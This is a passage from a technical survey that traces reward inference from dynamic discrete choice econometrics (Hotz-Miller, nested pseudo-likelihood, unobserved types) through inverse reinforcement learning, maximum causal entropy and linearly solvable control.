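Hotz and Miller had less success in recovering the rewards themselves. They tried three models of what children cost parents and what parents gain from them, and statistical tests rejected all three, even the most flexible (p = 0.003). In that model the estimated discount factor was 0.65 with a standard error of 0.68, so the estimate was consistent with almost any degree of foresight. The estimates of yearly spending on a child were implausibly low.

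Hotz and Miller nevertheless saw an advantage in being able to reject a model. Earlier researchers, including Wolpin, had assumed that a child's costs and benefits stay the same as the child grows, because maximum likelihood estimation would otherwise have been infeasible. Hotz and Miller's estimator required less computation, so they could test this assumption, and they rejected it. Their application is good evidence that the method makes large models manageable, but we learn little from it about what the couples wanted.

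### Simulated futures and noisy frequencies

Many decisions have no irreversible option like sterilisation. A worker who changes jobs can change back, so the number of possible futures multiplies with every period. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) samples futures instead of listing them. For each observation and each action the person could have taken, the estimator draws one future path from the estimated choice and transition probabilities, then adds up the discounted rewards and expected shocks along it. A single path gives a poor estimate of a value, but the errors average out over many observations. The paths don't depend on θ, so the estimator can reuse them for every trial value.

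They tested the method on bus records simulated from a version of Rust's model with known costs. In one experiment the true replacement cost was 8. Across 100 samples of 10,000 monthly observations each, the maximum likelihood estimates averaged 8.04 and the two-step estimates 6.51. With 50,000 observations per sample, the two-step average was still only 7.58.

The errors came mainly from the first step. When Hotz and colleagues used the true replacement probabilities in the log ratios and kept the simulated paths, the average at the smaller sample size rose to 7.97. A bus with a new engine had about a 0.03% chance of replacement each month, so many mileage cells contained no replacements. They had to leave those cells out because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Each remaining cell had at least one replacement, which made replacement look more common, and therefore cheaper, than it was.

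Averaging the frequencies of neighbouring mileage cells raised the estimate to about 7.5. In a second experiment, where engines were cheap and few buses reached high mileages, the same kind of smoothing usually made the estimates worse. The estimate can therefore depend on how much the researcher chooses to smooth.

### Nested pseudo-likelihood

Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira found a way to recover most of the lost precision. Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, a working paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2002, asked why anyone should solve the decision problem exactly while the trial parameters are still far from the final estimates. Their nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm improves the solution and the estimates together. It starts with rough choice probabilities and repeats two steps:

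1. Use the current probabilities to calculate Q_θ, as Hotz and Miller did, and find the θ that makes the observed choices most probable.
2. Put this θ and its Q_θ into the logit formula to get new choice probabilities.

MDP researchers call the second step policy improvement. The new probabilities describe the best choices today for someone who will follow the old probabilities from the next period on. The first round gives Hotz and Miller's estimate. If the rounds converge, the final estimate satisfies the same conditions as the maximum likelihood estimate from NFXP.

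The algorithm works because small errors in the choice probabilities hardly affect the values calculated from them. The optimal probabilities maximise value, and value changes little near its maximum. In the earlier example of the commuter choosing between the train and the bus, the best policy takes the train 73% of the time and gives a total of 0.313. Taking it 70% of the time lowers the total only to 0.311. Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that the derivative of the values with respect to the probabilities is exactly zero at the solution. So in large samples, if the initial probabilities are consistent estimates, every round, including the first, gives estimates as precise as maximum likelihood.

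Rawat and Rust describe the two-step estimator as less efficient than NFXP. Aguirregabiria and Mira's proof implies that this disadvantage disappears as the sample grows for the version that maximises this pseudo-likelihood. But their experiments with Rust's bus model show that it can be large in samples of ordinary size. The table gives the average size of the error, as a percentage of the true value, over 500 artificial samples of 5,000 observations.

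| Starting probabilities and parameter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed frequencies: replacement cost | 9.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Smoothed frequencies: rise in operating cost | 17.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Random numbers: replacement cost | 29.8% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Random numbers: rise in operating cost | 724% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 11.4% |

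One extra round removes nearly all the avoidable error, even if the starting probabilities are random numbers. Aguirregabiria and Mira explain that the probabilities used in the second round are the first to reflect the model's assumptions about rewards and shocks. They tested only a model with two actions and one state variable, so their results don't show how many rounds a richer model would need.

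Nested pseudo-likelihood was also faster than NFXP. With 500 mileage cells and two parameters, it took 51 seconds on a 1990s personal computer. NFXP took 955 seconds when it started from zero and 553 seconds with better starting values.

### Constrained optimisation

Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd (2012) proposed another way to avoid solving the model exactly during the search. They used standard optimisation software to choose the parameters θ and the values Q together, maximising the likelihood subject to the soft Bellman equation. The equation has to hold only when the software stops, so the trial values along the way can violate it. This method also gives the maximum likelihood estimate, so it could improve on NFXP only in speed and convenience.

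Su and Judd reported that their method was much faster. In a reply, Iskhakov and colleagues (2016), who included Rust, pointed out that the version of NFXP in the comparison solved its inner loop by slow repeated substitution instead of Newton's method, which Rust had used in 1987. According to Rawat and Rust, the two approaches take roughly the same time once NFXP uses Newton's method, though NFXP is faster on test problems with large samples. Rust has an interest in this dispute, but his group's explanation fits the step counts for his original model.

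Researchers are still working to make estimation faster. Rawat and Rust cite Oğuz and Bray (2026), who removed the inner loop by using a dual form of the Bellman equation and reported speedups of up to about a thousand times.

### People who differ in unobserved ways

Some couples want large families and others don't, and the data may not record which do. This was a serious problem for two-step estimators. Their first step requires the choice probabilities of each type of couple in each state, and researchers can't count how often each type makes each choice without knowing which couples belong to it. The shocks can't represent these differences, because conditional independence rules out shocks that persist as a wish for a large family does. Aguirregabiria and Mira's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* lists such permanent differences among the problems that these models share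 with other discrete choice models.

Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, extended two-step estimators to handle unobserved types, which they noted economists had thought impossible. They used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method for missing data. The analyst chooses the number of types and guesses the probability that each couple belongs to each type. These probabilities serve as weights, so a couple with a 70% chance of being the first type counts as 0.7 of an observation when the analyst estimates that type's choice probabilities. The analyst then estimates the rewards, uses Bayes's rule to update each couple's type probabilities from its whole history, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

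*Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, in the version published in 2011, allows a person's type either to stay fixed or to change over time according to a Markov process. It also widens the class of problems in which a few choice probabilities are enough to calculate the value of the future, as they are when sterilisation is an option.

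Bayesian methods can also relax the assumptions about the shocks. Rawat and Rust credit Imai and colleagues (2009) and Norets (2009) with simulating the unobserved variables along with the parameters, which lets researchers drop the assumptions of a Gumbel distribution and conditional independence.

### The dual of the log-sum

Hotz and Miller had proved that analysts could recover value differences under many shock distributions, but they gave no convenient way to calculate them when the shocks are not Gumbel. Khai Chiong, Alfred Galichon and Matthew Shum used convex analysis to develop a general method in *Duality in Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016).

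Let G(Q) be the average value of the best action, which for Gumbel shocks is the log-sum, log Σ exp(Q(a)). Its convex dual is a function of the choice probabilities:

G*(p) = max over Q of [ Σ p(a) Q(a) − G(Q) ].

To find the maximum for Gumbel shocks, we set the derivative with respect to each Q(a) to zero. This gives p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), which is the logit rule. The Q that solves the problem is therefore log p(a) plus a constant, just as in Hotz and Miller's inversion. Substituting it back gives G*(p) = Σ p(a) log p(a), which is minus the entropy. Taking the dual a second time returns the log-sum:

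G(Q) = max over p of [ Σ p(a) Q(a) + H(p) ].

This is the reward-plus-entropy objective that gave the commuter's 73%. Chiong, Galichon and Shum arrived at the entropy term by asking how to invert choice probabilities, without having to assume that anyone values randomness.

The same argument works for other distributions of the shocks, with a different function in place of entropy. That function always equals the average shock that people receive from the action they choose. To compute it, the analyst draws many sets of shocks, with one shock for each action, and assigns each set to an action. The best assignment maximizes the total of the chosen shocks while giving each action its observed share of the sets. Economists already had fast methods for this problem, because it has the same form as matching workers to jobs. The "prices" that support the best assignment give the differences in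 Q between actions.

### How econometricians judged the estimators

Econometricians judged these methods mainly by how accurately they recover the parameters of the reward function and how accurately they measure the uncertainty of those estimates. Hotz and Miller analysed their estimator's behaviour in large samples in a long appendix. They derived standard errors that allow for noise in the first-step probabilities, which ordinary standard errors would treat as exact. In the contraception study, the correction was negligible. Rawat and Rust cite later work by Chernozhukov and colleagues (2022), who changed the estimator itself to correct for first-step errors.

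Efficiency mattered because data were scarce. A researcher with 2,000 couples cannot easily collect 20,000, so an estimator that wastes information may leave the sign of an effect in doubt. Allowing for unobserved types mattered because leaving them out can produce estimates that are precise but wrong, and a larger sample will not correct them.

The main purpose was still to predict the effects of new policies, but the two-step shortcut is of limited use for this. Hotz and Miller noted that an analyst can reuse observed choice probabilities for a new situation only if somebody in the data already behaves as people would behave there. For example, the choices of older couples may show what younger ones will do later, but no couple in the survey had lived under an untried policy. To predict the response to such a policy, the researcher generally has to solve the decision problem under the new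 conditions, though only once for each policy rather than once for each trial value of θ.

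## From inverse reinforcement learning to maximum causal entropy

Machine learning researchers took up the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour eleven years after Rust published his bus study. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) asked how to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising. In this field, an "agent" is anything that makes decisions, whether a person, an animal or a program. In his formulation, the researcher has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Rust had worked from much the same materials: Zurcher's decisions, the odometer readings and the monthly mileage probabilities. Rudolf Kalman had posed a version of the problem in control engineering, called inverse optimal control, in 1964.

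The first algorithms came two years after Russell's paper, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. Scientists who study how animals and people learn could use the algorithms to infer the rewards their subjects pursue, which can't be observed directly. Engineers could use them to teach a machine a skill from an expert's behavior. For this second use, any reward function that makes the machine perform well is good enough, even if the expert was pursuing a different one.

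### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Suppose that we know the expert's whole policy, that the expert always takes a single action a* in each state, and that the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let V(s) be the value of following the expert's policy from state *s*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the condition that Ng and Russell proved. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state and for every other action *a*,

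Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The present reward does not depend on the expert's action, so the condition involves only future rewards. V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights determined by the policy and the transition probabilities. The condition is therefore a set of linear inequalities in the rewards.

A great many reward functions satisfy all of them. A reward of zero in every state does, because if nothing matters to the expert then every policy is optimal. Doubling the rewards in any solution gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. (Econometricians' statistical degeneracy is a different trouble, in which almost no reward function can explain the data.)

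Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that changing the scale of the rewards never changes the optimal policy. Other differences between reward functions do change it, though perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. A driver who always takes the same quiet road to work might be avoiding traffic or enjoying the view, and the two explanations imply different routes in another city.

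Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. They looked for the reward function with the largest total margin, summed over all states, between the expert's action and the next best one. They had to cap the size of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every margin by ten. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the total absolute reward, which favours reward functions with rewards in only a few states. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, solves the resulting problem efficiently. When the researcher has only sample paths of the expert's behaviour, they proposed a third algorithm that repeatedly compares the expert with a growing set of candidate policies.

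Preferring a wide margin is reasonable if the expert is nearly perfect. It would work poorly for Harold Zurcher, who replaced engines at such varied mileages that keeping an engine and replacing it must often have been close in value. Ng and Russell listed imperfect experts among the problems for later work.

### Margins between whole plans

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), applied the margin to complete policies. A planner assigns a cost to each feature of the terrain and looks for the lowest-cost route, and the method adjusts these costs until the planner imitates the teacher. According to Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006), the teacher's examples should have a lower cost than any alternative, by a margin that grows with the "loss", a measure of how far the alternative departs from the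 example. The required margin is therefore small for a route that differs from the teacher's by one street and large for one that crosses a different part of town.

This gives the learner a definite answer, but it handles inconsistent demonstrations poorly. If a driver takes one route on Monday and another on Tuesday between the same two places, no set of costs can make each route's total lower than the other's. The method also produces no probabilities, so it can't measure how unlikely Tuesday's choice was.

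### Matching feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a machine that could drive as well as a person, and gave up on finding the expert's true reward function. They remarked that they could drive competently but could not write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car.

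The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the policy's discounted feature totals, a fact that Hotz and Miller's estimator also relies on. If the learner finds a policy with the same totals as the expert's, the two policies have exactly the same value, whatever the true weights are. If the totals differ, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the gap in value is no greater than the distance between the two lists of totals.

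Their algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the margin falls below a chosen tolerance.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the search ends after a limited number of rounds. Their limits on the number of rounds, and on the number of demonstrations that suffice, depend on the number of features but not the number of states. This matters for driving, which has few relevant features but an enormous number of possible traffic situations.

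When the search ends, there may be no single policy in the collection that matches the expert. The learner may then have to mix policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip and following it to the end. This mixture can behave very differently from the expert. For example, if speed is the only feature and the expert always drives at 60 miles an hour, any positive weight on speed makes the car's top speed optimal, say 90, and any negative weight makes its lowest speed optimal, say 30. Choosing between these two policies with equal probability matches the expert's average speed, and therefore the expert's expected reward for any weight on speed, but the learner never drives at 60.

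### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Instead of selecting one reward function by a rule of thumb, a Bayesian assigns a probability to each candidate before seeing the data and revises it afterwards. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach, which requires a likelihood, and so a model of how an imperfect expert behaves. They assumed that

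π(a | s) is proportional to exp( α Q*(s, a) ),

where Q* is the choice-specific value from the ordinary Bellman equation and α represents confidence in the expert's ability.

This rule has the same form as Rust's logit rule, with α in place of 1/σ, but it uses different values. Q* is the value of an action if the expert chooses perfectly from the next period on, even though the model allows the expert to take a second-best action in any period. Rust's Zurcher knows that new shocks will arrive every month, and his values include the average benefit of responding to them. Ramachandran and Amir thus used the softmax rule for choices but the maximum in the recursion for values, where Rust had the log-sum. They also treated the denominator of the softmax as a constant when they calculated the probability of each reward function, although it changes with the rewards.

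Ramachandran and Amir's approach gives a probabilistic interpretation of some earlier rules of thumb. If the expert is optimal and the researcher knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, under which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir preferred to average all reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, because the probability distribution often has several peaks. They proved that the optimal policy for this average reward minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward.

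They ran their tests on simulated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One kind of expert had learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimum, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the Bayesian estimates of the rewards were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and they led to better policies. Both kinds of expert were imperfect, so the comparison favoured a method designed to tolerate mistakes.

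### A probability for every route

Brian Ziebart and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that feature totals match, and used Jaynes's principle to choose among the many ways of meeting it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey outlined the idea in a short abstract titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the full paper of the same title, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered all probability distributions over complete paths, such as a driver's possible routes from home to work. Of the distributions whose average feature totals equal the demonstrated ones, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which makes some routes more probable than others only as far as the totals require.

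As in Jaynes's crystal, the solution is exponential:

P(path) = exp( Σₖ θₖ Fₖ(path) ) / Z,

where Fₖ(path) is the total of feature *k* along the path, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The weights θ play the part of the reward weights, so routes with equal rewards are equally likely. This is McFadden's logit formula with whole routes as the options.

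A city has far too many routes to list, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the list by working backwards from the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum over all paths that start at *s*. Every such path begins with some action *a* and then continues from the state s′ to which it leads, so

Z(s) = Σₐ exp( r(s, a) ) Z(s′).

If we take logarithms and write V(s) for log Z(s), this becomes

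V(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + V(s′) ),

which is the soft Bellman equation for a world without chance or discounting. Dividing each term of the sum by Z(s) gives the probability of each turn.

Ziebart and colleagues used a small road map to show how this differs from a softmax over ordinary values. Three routes lead from A to B, all with the same reward. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A before they split, while route 3 is separate. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, the two roads out of A have equal values, so half of the drivers take route 3 and a quarter take each of the others. In the maximum entropy model, a third take each route. The fork ahead adds log 2 to the soft value of the shared road, so twice as many drivers take that road as take route 3.

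They considered the uneven split a fault, known in work on language models as label bias. Under it, the best route may not be the most probable one, and routes with equal rewards can have different probabilities. The even split has a drawback too. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most people would regard them as one route, and giving each of the three routes a probability of one third repeats the error of the red and blue buses.

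### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on satellite positioning records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles and did over 3,000 hours of driving in 12 weeks. The researchers fitted these records to a map with more than 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or went round in circles. They trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the remaining 7,403 trips.

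The reward for a route depended on 22 weighted counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Each trip had its own destination, where the reward stopped accumulating, but the weights were the same for all trips, so the researchers could learn from every trip at once. To save time, they fitted the weights on a restricted set of reasonably good routes.

Each model had to predict the route from its start and destination. The simplest alternative predicted the fastest route from road speeds. The others were maximum margin planning and the softmax over ordinary values. The researchers tested the softmax in two ways, predicting either its most probable route or the route with the highest total learned reward.

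| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax over ordinary values, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over ordinary values, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

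The maximum entropy model was better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. But when each model had to predict the single most likely route, it beat its closest rival by only about one percentage point. Learning the drivers' costs, instead of assuming that they minimise time, improved these predictions by about five points. The model's advantage was clearer in the probabilities it gave to the drivers' actual routes, where its average log-probability was 1.06 higher than the ordinary softmax's. If the logarithms are natural, it typically gave the actual route almost three times the probability that the softmax did.

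Because the model assigns probabilities to routes, the same calculation can also be used with Bayes's rule to infer where a driver is going from the first part of the trip, which a list of costs alone would not allow. A taxi heading west is probably not bound for the east side of the city, because few efficient routes there begin that way.

In 2009 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reported in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that a version with information on time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion matched 82.6% of the distance. They also tried the method on a day's activities for 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. The method needed 118.3 bits to encode an average day, slightly fewer than the 122.6 needed by a model that predicted each activity from the previous one.

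### When outcomes are uncertain

On a road map a left turn always leads to the same street. In many other problems, including Zurcher's, an action can have several outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues had tried to cover such cases in 2008. They imagined fixing in advance the outcome of every action in every state, which turns the problem into an ordinary map, and then averaging over all the possible maps. The average was too hard to compute. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and used a single normalising sum for all the maps, which gives

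P(path) ≈ exp( Σₖ θₖ Fₖ(path) ) × (probability of the outcomes along the path) / Z.

For example, suppose a driver can take the main road, with a reward of −3, or a shortcut over a railway crossing. The shortcut has a reward of 0 if the crossing is open and −10 if it is closed. Each happens half the time, and the driver finds out only on arrival. The shortcut is worth −5 on average, so a sensible driver would rarely take it.

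In the approximate formula, the weight of the shortcut is ½exp(0) + ½exp(−10), which is almost exactly a half. Its value is the logarithm of that, about −0.7, so the model predicts that drivers take it 91% of the time. The possible delay barely affects the prediction, because exp(−10) is tiny compared with exp(0). The full average over maps would give 48%, which is also wrong, because it describes drivers who know in advance whether the crossing is open and who take the shortcut nearly always when it is open and hardly ever when it is closed.

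Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the fault to this treatment of chance. In the path-based model, the value of an action is log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)). The agent acts as if it could choose the next state and incur a penalty of −log p(s′ | s, a). A driver in this model can in effect choose to find the crossing open by giving up log 2, or about 0.7, units of reward.

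### Causal entropy

The remedy was to change the entropy. For a sequence of actions, given the states, the usual conditional entropy measures how uncertain the actions are to someone who has seen the whole sequence of states, including those that came later:

H(A | S) = Σₜ H( aₜ | all states, earlier actions ).

For Zurcher's buses this quantity is close to zero. The mileage count drops back to zero after a replacement, so anyone who has the complete mileage record can read off nearly all of his decisions. Zurcher himself had no such record of the future. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each action given only what was known when he took it:

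H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H( aₜ | states up to t, earlier actions ).

Communication engineers developed causal entropy for channels with feedback. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature totals, with the transition probabilities fixed at their known values.

They had been close to this result the year before. In their 2009 paper, they called the earlier treatment of chance approximate and offered an exact recursion in its place. As printed, that recursion has Z(s′) in the exponent where the 2010 version has log Z(s′). The difference is probably a misprint, because the recursion needs the logarithm to reduce to their own formula for roads when outcomes are certain.

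### Deriving the soft Bellman equation

Suppose that the problem lasts for T periods, and let f̃ₖ be the average total of feature *k* in the demonstrations. The task is to choose a policy πₜ for each period to maximise

E[ Σₜ −log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ fₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = f̃ₖ for every feature *k*, and with the probabilities in each state adding up to 1. Ziebart and colleagues solved it with Lagrange multipliers, and the argument is easiest to follow backwards from the last period.

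1. Give the constraint on feature *k* a multiplier θₖ, and define r(s, a) = Σₖ θₖ fₖ(s, a). The Lagrangian is then

E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] − Σₖ θₖ f̃ₖ.

The final sum does not depend on the policy, so for given multipliers the best policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, with the multipliers acting as reward weights.

2. In the last period nothing follows, so in each state we maximise Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − log π(a | s) ]. This is the commuter's problem with σ = 1. The solution is the logit formula, and the maximum is the log-sum, V_T(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) ).

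3. In any earlier period, an action brings its reward now and the average of the next period's values later:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

Earlier decisions affect how often the agent reaches state *s*, but not what is best once it is there. So we face the static problem again, with Qₜ in place of the reward, and the solution is

πₜ(a | s) = exp( Qₜ(s, a) ) / Σ_b exp( Qₜ(s, b) ), with Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp( Qₜ(s, a) ).

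Substituting the definition of Qₜ gives

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ).

The model now accounts for chance by taking an ordinary average of values. In the railway example, the shortcut is worth −5, and the predicted share of drivers who take it falls from 91% to 12%. If we discount future rewards and entropy by β per period and let the number of periods grow without limit, the time subscripts disappear and we get the soft Bellman equation that Rust derived from Gumbel shocks.

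The word "softmax" can confuse readers who move between the two literatures. Ziebart and colleagues used it for the log-sum, because the log-sum is a softened maximum, but most machine learning researchers now use it for the choice probabilities.

The derivation requires that some policy can achieve the demonstrated totals and that every action has a positive probability. It requires no explanation of why people's choices vary. In the 2009 paper, Ziebart and colleagues mentioned that the agent may have information the observer lacks, or that its choices may be inherently random. The first is Rust's interpretation of the shocks.

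### Fitting the weights

It remains to find the weights θ that make the predicted totals equal the demonstrated ones. With the best policy for given weights substituted in, the Lagrangian becomes E[ V₁(s₁) ] − Σₖ θₖ f̃ₖ, and the right weights minimise it. A small increase in θₖ raises the first term by the total of feature *k* that the model predicts. The policy changes slightly too, but since it was already optimal, that has no effect to a first approximation. The negative of this function is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, so its derivative is

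∂(log-likelihood) / ∂θₖ = f̃ₖ − E[ Σₜ fₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

or the demonstrated total minus the predicted total. If the model predicts more left turns than the drivers made, the computer lowers the weight on left turns. Anas had found the same condition for the static logit model in 1983.

Each adjustment takes two passes. A backward pass solves for the values and the policy, and a forward pass follows the policy from the starting states to calculate how often the agent will visit each state and take each action. The calculation has a loop within a loop, as in Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. The function to be minimised is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Ziebart and colleagues considered this an advantage over the softmax of ordinary values, whose likelihood can have several peaks.

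The demonstrated totals reflect luck on particular trips as well as the drivers' choices. In a small sample, that luck may be unusual enough that no policy can reproduce the totals under the known transition probabilities. Maximizing the likelihood is exactly equivalent to solving the matching problem when the researcher calculates both sets of totals with the same transition probabilities.

Maximum entropy determines which policy to predict, but it doesn't remove all of Ng and Russell's ambiguity about rewards. Suppose we add some amount to the agent's reward when it arrives in each state and subtract the same amount at its next decision, adding nothing in the final state. The total reward for every path from a given start changes by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same even though the reward function looks quite different. Researchers usually get definite weights because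 they consider only rewards built from a short list of features, so they should be no more confident in the weights than they are in the list.

### Prediction in the worst case

Ziebart and colleagues justified using Jaynes's principle to choose a policy by treating the choice as a forecasting problem. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible action and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action that occurs. The forecaster knows the transition probabilities and the feature totals but nothing else about the behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the maximum causal entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case penalty.

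We can see why from the softmax rule, which makes log π(a | s) equal to Q(s, a) − V(s). When we add these terms along a path and average, the values of successive states cancel, and the result depends on the behaviour only through its feature totals. This forecaster therefore has the same average log loss for every behaviour with the right totals. One of those behaviours is the maximum causal entropy policy itself, and no other forecast could do better against it. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, a forecaster who knows more about people's habits should be able to improve on it.

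### Tests with random outcomes

The Pittsburgh results cannot show whether causal entropy improves on path entropy, because the two models are identical when outcomes are certain. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues compared the models directly by simulating three agents that chase or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid, where an attempted move succeeds with a probability between 20% and 100%. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' moves better than the path-based one in six versions of the game. The agents planned optimally over time horizons of varying length, so neither model had an advantage from having generated the data.

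In another simulation, the researchers recorded five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter, each 100 time steps long, and learned a cost function from them. Maximum margin planning produced a poor controller, since no cost function made such erratic flying optimal. The controller based on causal entropy was always at least as good as the demonstrations and often better. A third experiment modeled a mechanic who tests and repairs parts of a car that won't start. The model predicted the mechanic's actions better than past frequencies did, even with a tenth of the training data, though frequencies are a weak baseline when there are so many possible situations.

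All three tests used artificial data. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (December 2010), brought this work together and added predictions of how real pedestrians move, based on several weeks of indoor recordings.

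## Soft reinforcement learning and its use in reward inference

While Ziebart and his colleagues used the soft Bellman equation to explain behaviour, other researchers were using equations of the same form to produce it. An engineer who builds a robot controller specifies the reward, so it doesn't have to be inferred, and the ordinary Bellman equation already defines the best policy. These researchers replaced the maximum in that equation with a log-sum because it made some hard problems in control theory easy to solve and made trial and error more reliable in reinforcement learning.

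### Kappen's path integrals

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied systems that move continuously while random noise pushes them about, like a boat in choppy water. The controller pays for the states it passes through and for its effort, which costs in proportion to the square of the force it applies. The Bellman equation for such a problem is nonlinear, and solving it numerically becomes impractical with more than a few state variables. Kappen wrote the lowest expected future cost J as −λ log ψ and found that the equation for ψ is linear. Its solution gives

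J(x) = −λ log Σ exp( −S(path) / λ ),

where the sum (strictly an integral) covers every path that starts at x, S is the total cost of a path, and λ rises with the amount of noise. This is a log-sum over whole paths, like the one that Ziebart and his colleagues applied to taxi routes three years later. A computer can estimate it by simulating random paths.

In Kappen's main example, a drunken spider can walk home over a narrow bridge or take the longer way round a lake. If the spider sways only slightly, the bridge is better. If it sways a lot, it will probably fall in, so it should go round. The randomness comes from the environment, and the controller still applies one definite force in each state.

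The method works only if the noise and the control act in the same directions, with control penalized lightly where the noise is strong and heavily where it is weak. Kappen traced the logarithmic substitution to Schrödinger's work on quantum mechanics and its first use in control theory to a 1978 paper by W. H. Fleming.

### Todorov's linearly solvable problems

In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, found a similar shortcut for problems with separate states and time steps. Each state has "passive dynamics" p(s′ | s), the probabilities of the next state if the controller does nothing. Instead of picking from a list of actions, the controller chooses new probabilities u(s′ | s) directly. It pays a cost q(s) for being in the state, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

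Σₛ′ u(s′ | s) log[ u(s′ | s) / p(s′ | s) ],

which is zero if u equals p and grows as the two move apart. The lowest expected future cost v then satisfies

v(s) = q(s) − log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) exp( −v(s′) ).

Substituting z(s) = exp(−v(s)) turns this into a linear equation in z, z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) z(s′). The computer solves one set of linear equations without searching over actions.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. The best policy is to bias the coin until heads has a probability of 27%, because biasing it further would increase the divergence by more than it reduced the expected cost. The commuter with rewards of 0 and −1 took the bus with the same probability. The two problems are the same because the KL divergence from n equally likely outcomes is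 log n minus the entropy, so minimising cost plus divergence means maximising reward plus entropy.

Todorov's framework can also approximate ordinary decision problems. In one of his tests, which resembles Zurcher's job, a machine has 100 levels of wear and the operator decides in each period how much to spend on repairs. The policy from the linear approximation performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, whereas a random policy performed 64% worse. Todorov wrote that his work on discrete problems had no precursors, although Rust had published a log-sum recursion for them in 1987. Rust's recursion does not become linear, and Todorov's equation also stops being linear when the controller discounts the future.

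Few decision-makers can choose probabilities directly. In the path-based model of 2008, drivers at the railway crossing implicitly had this ability, which is why the model overrated the shortcut.

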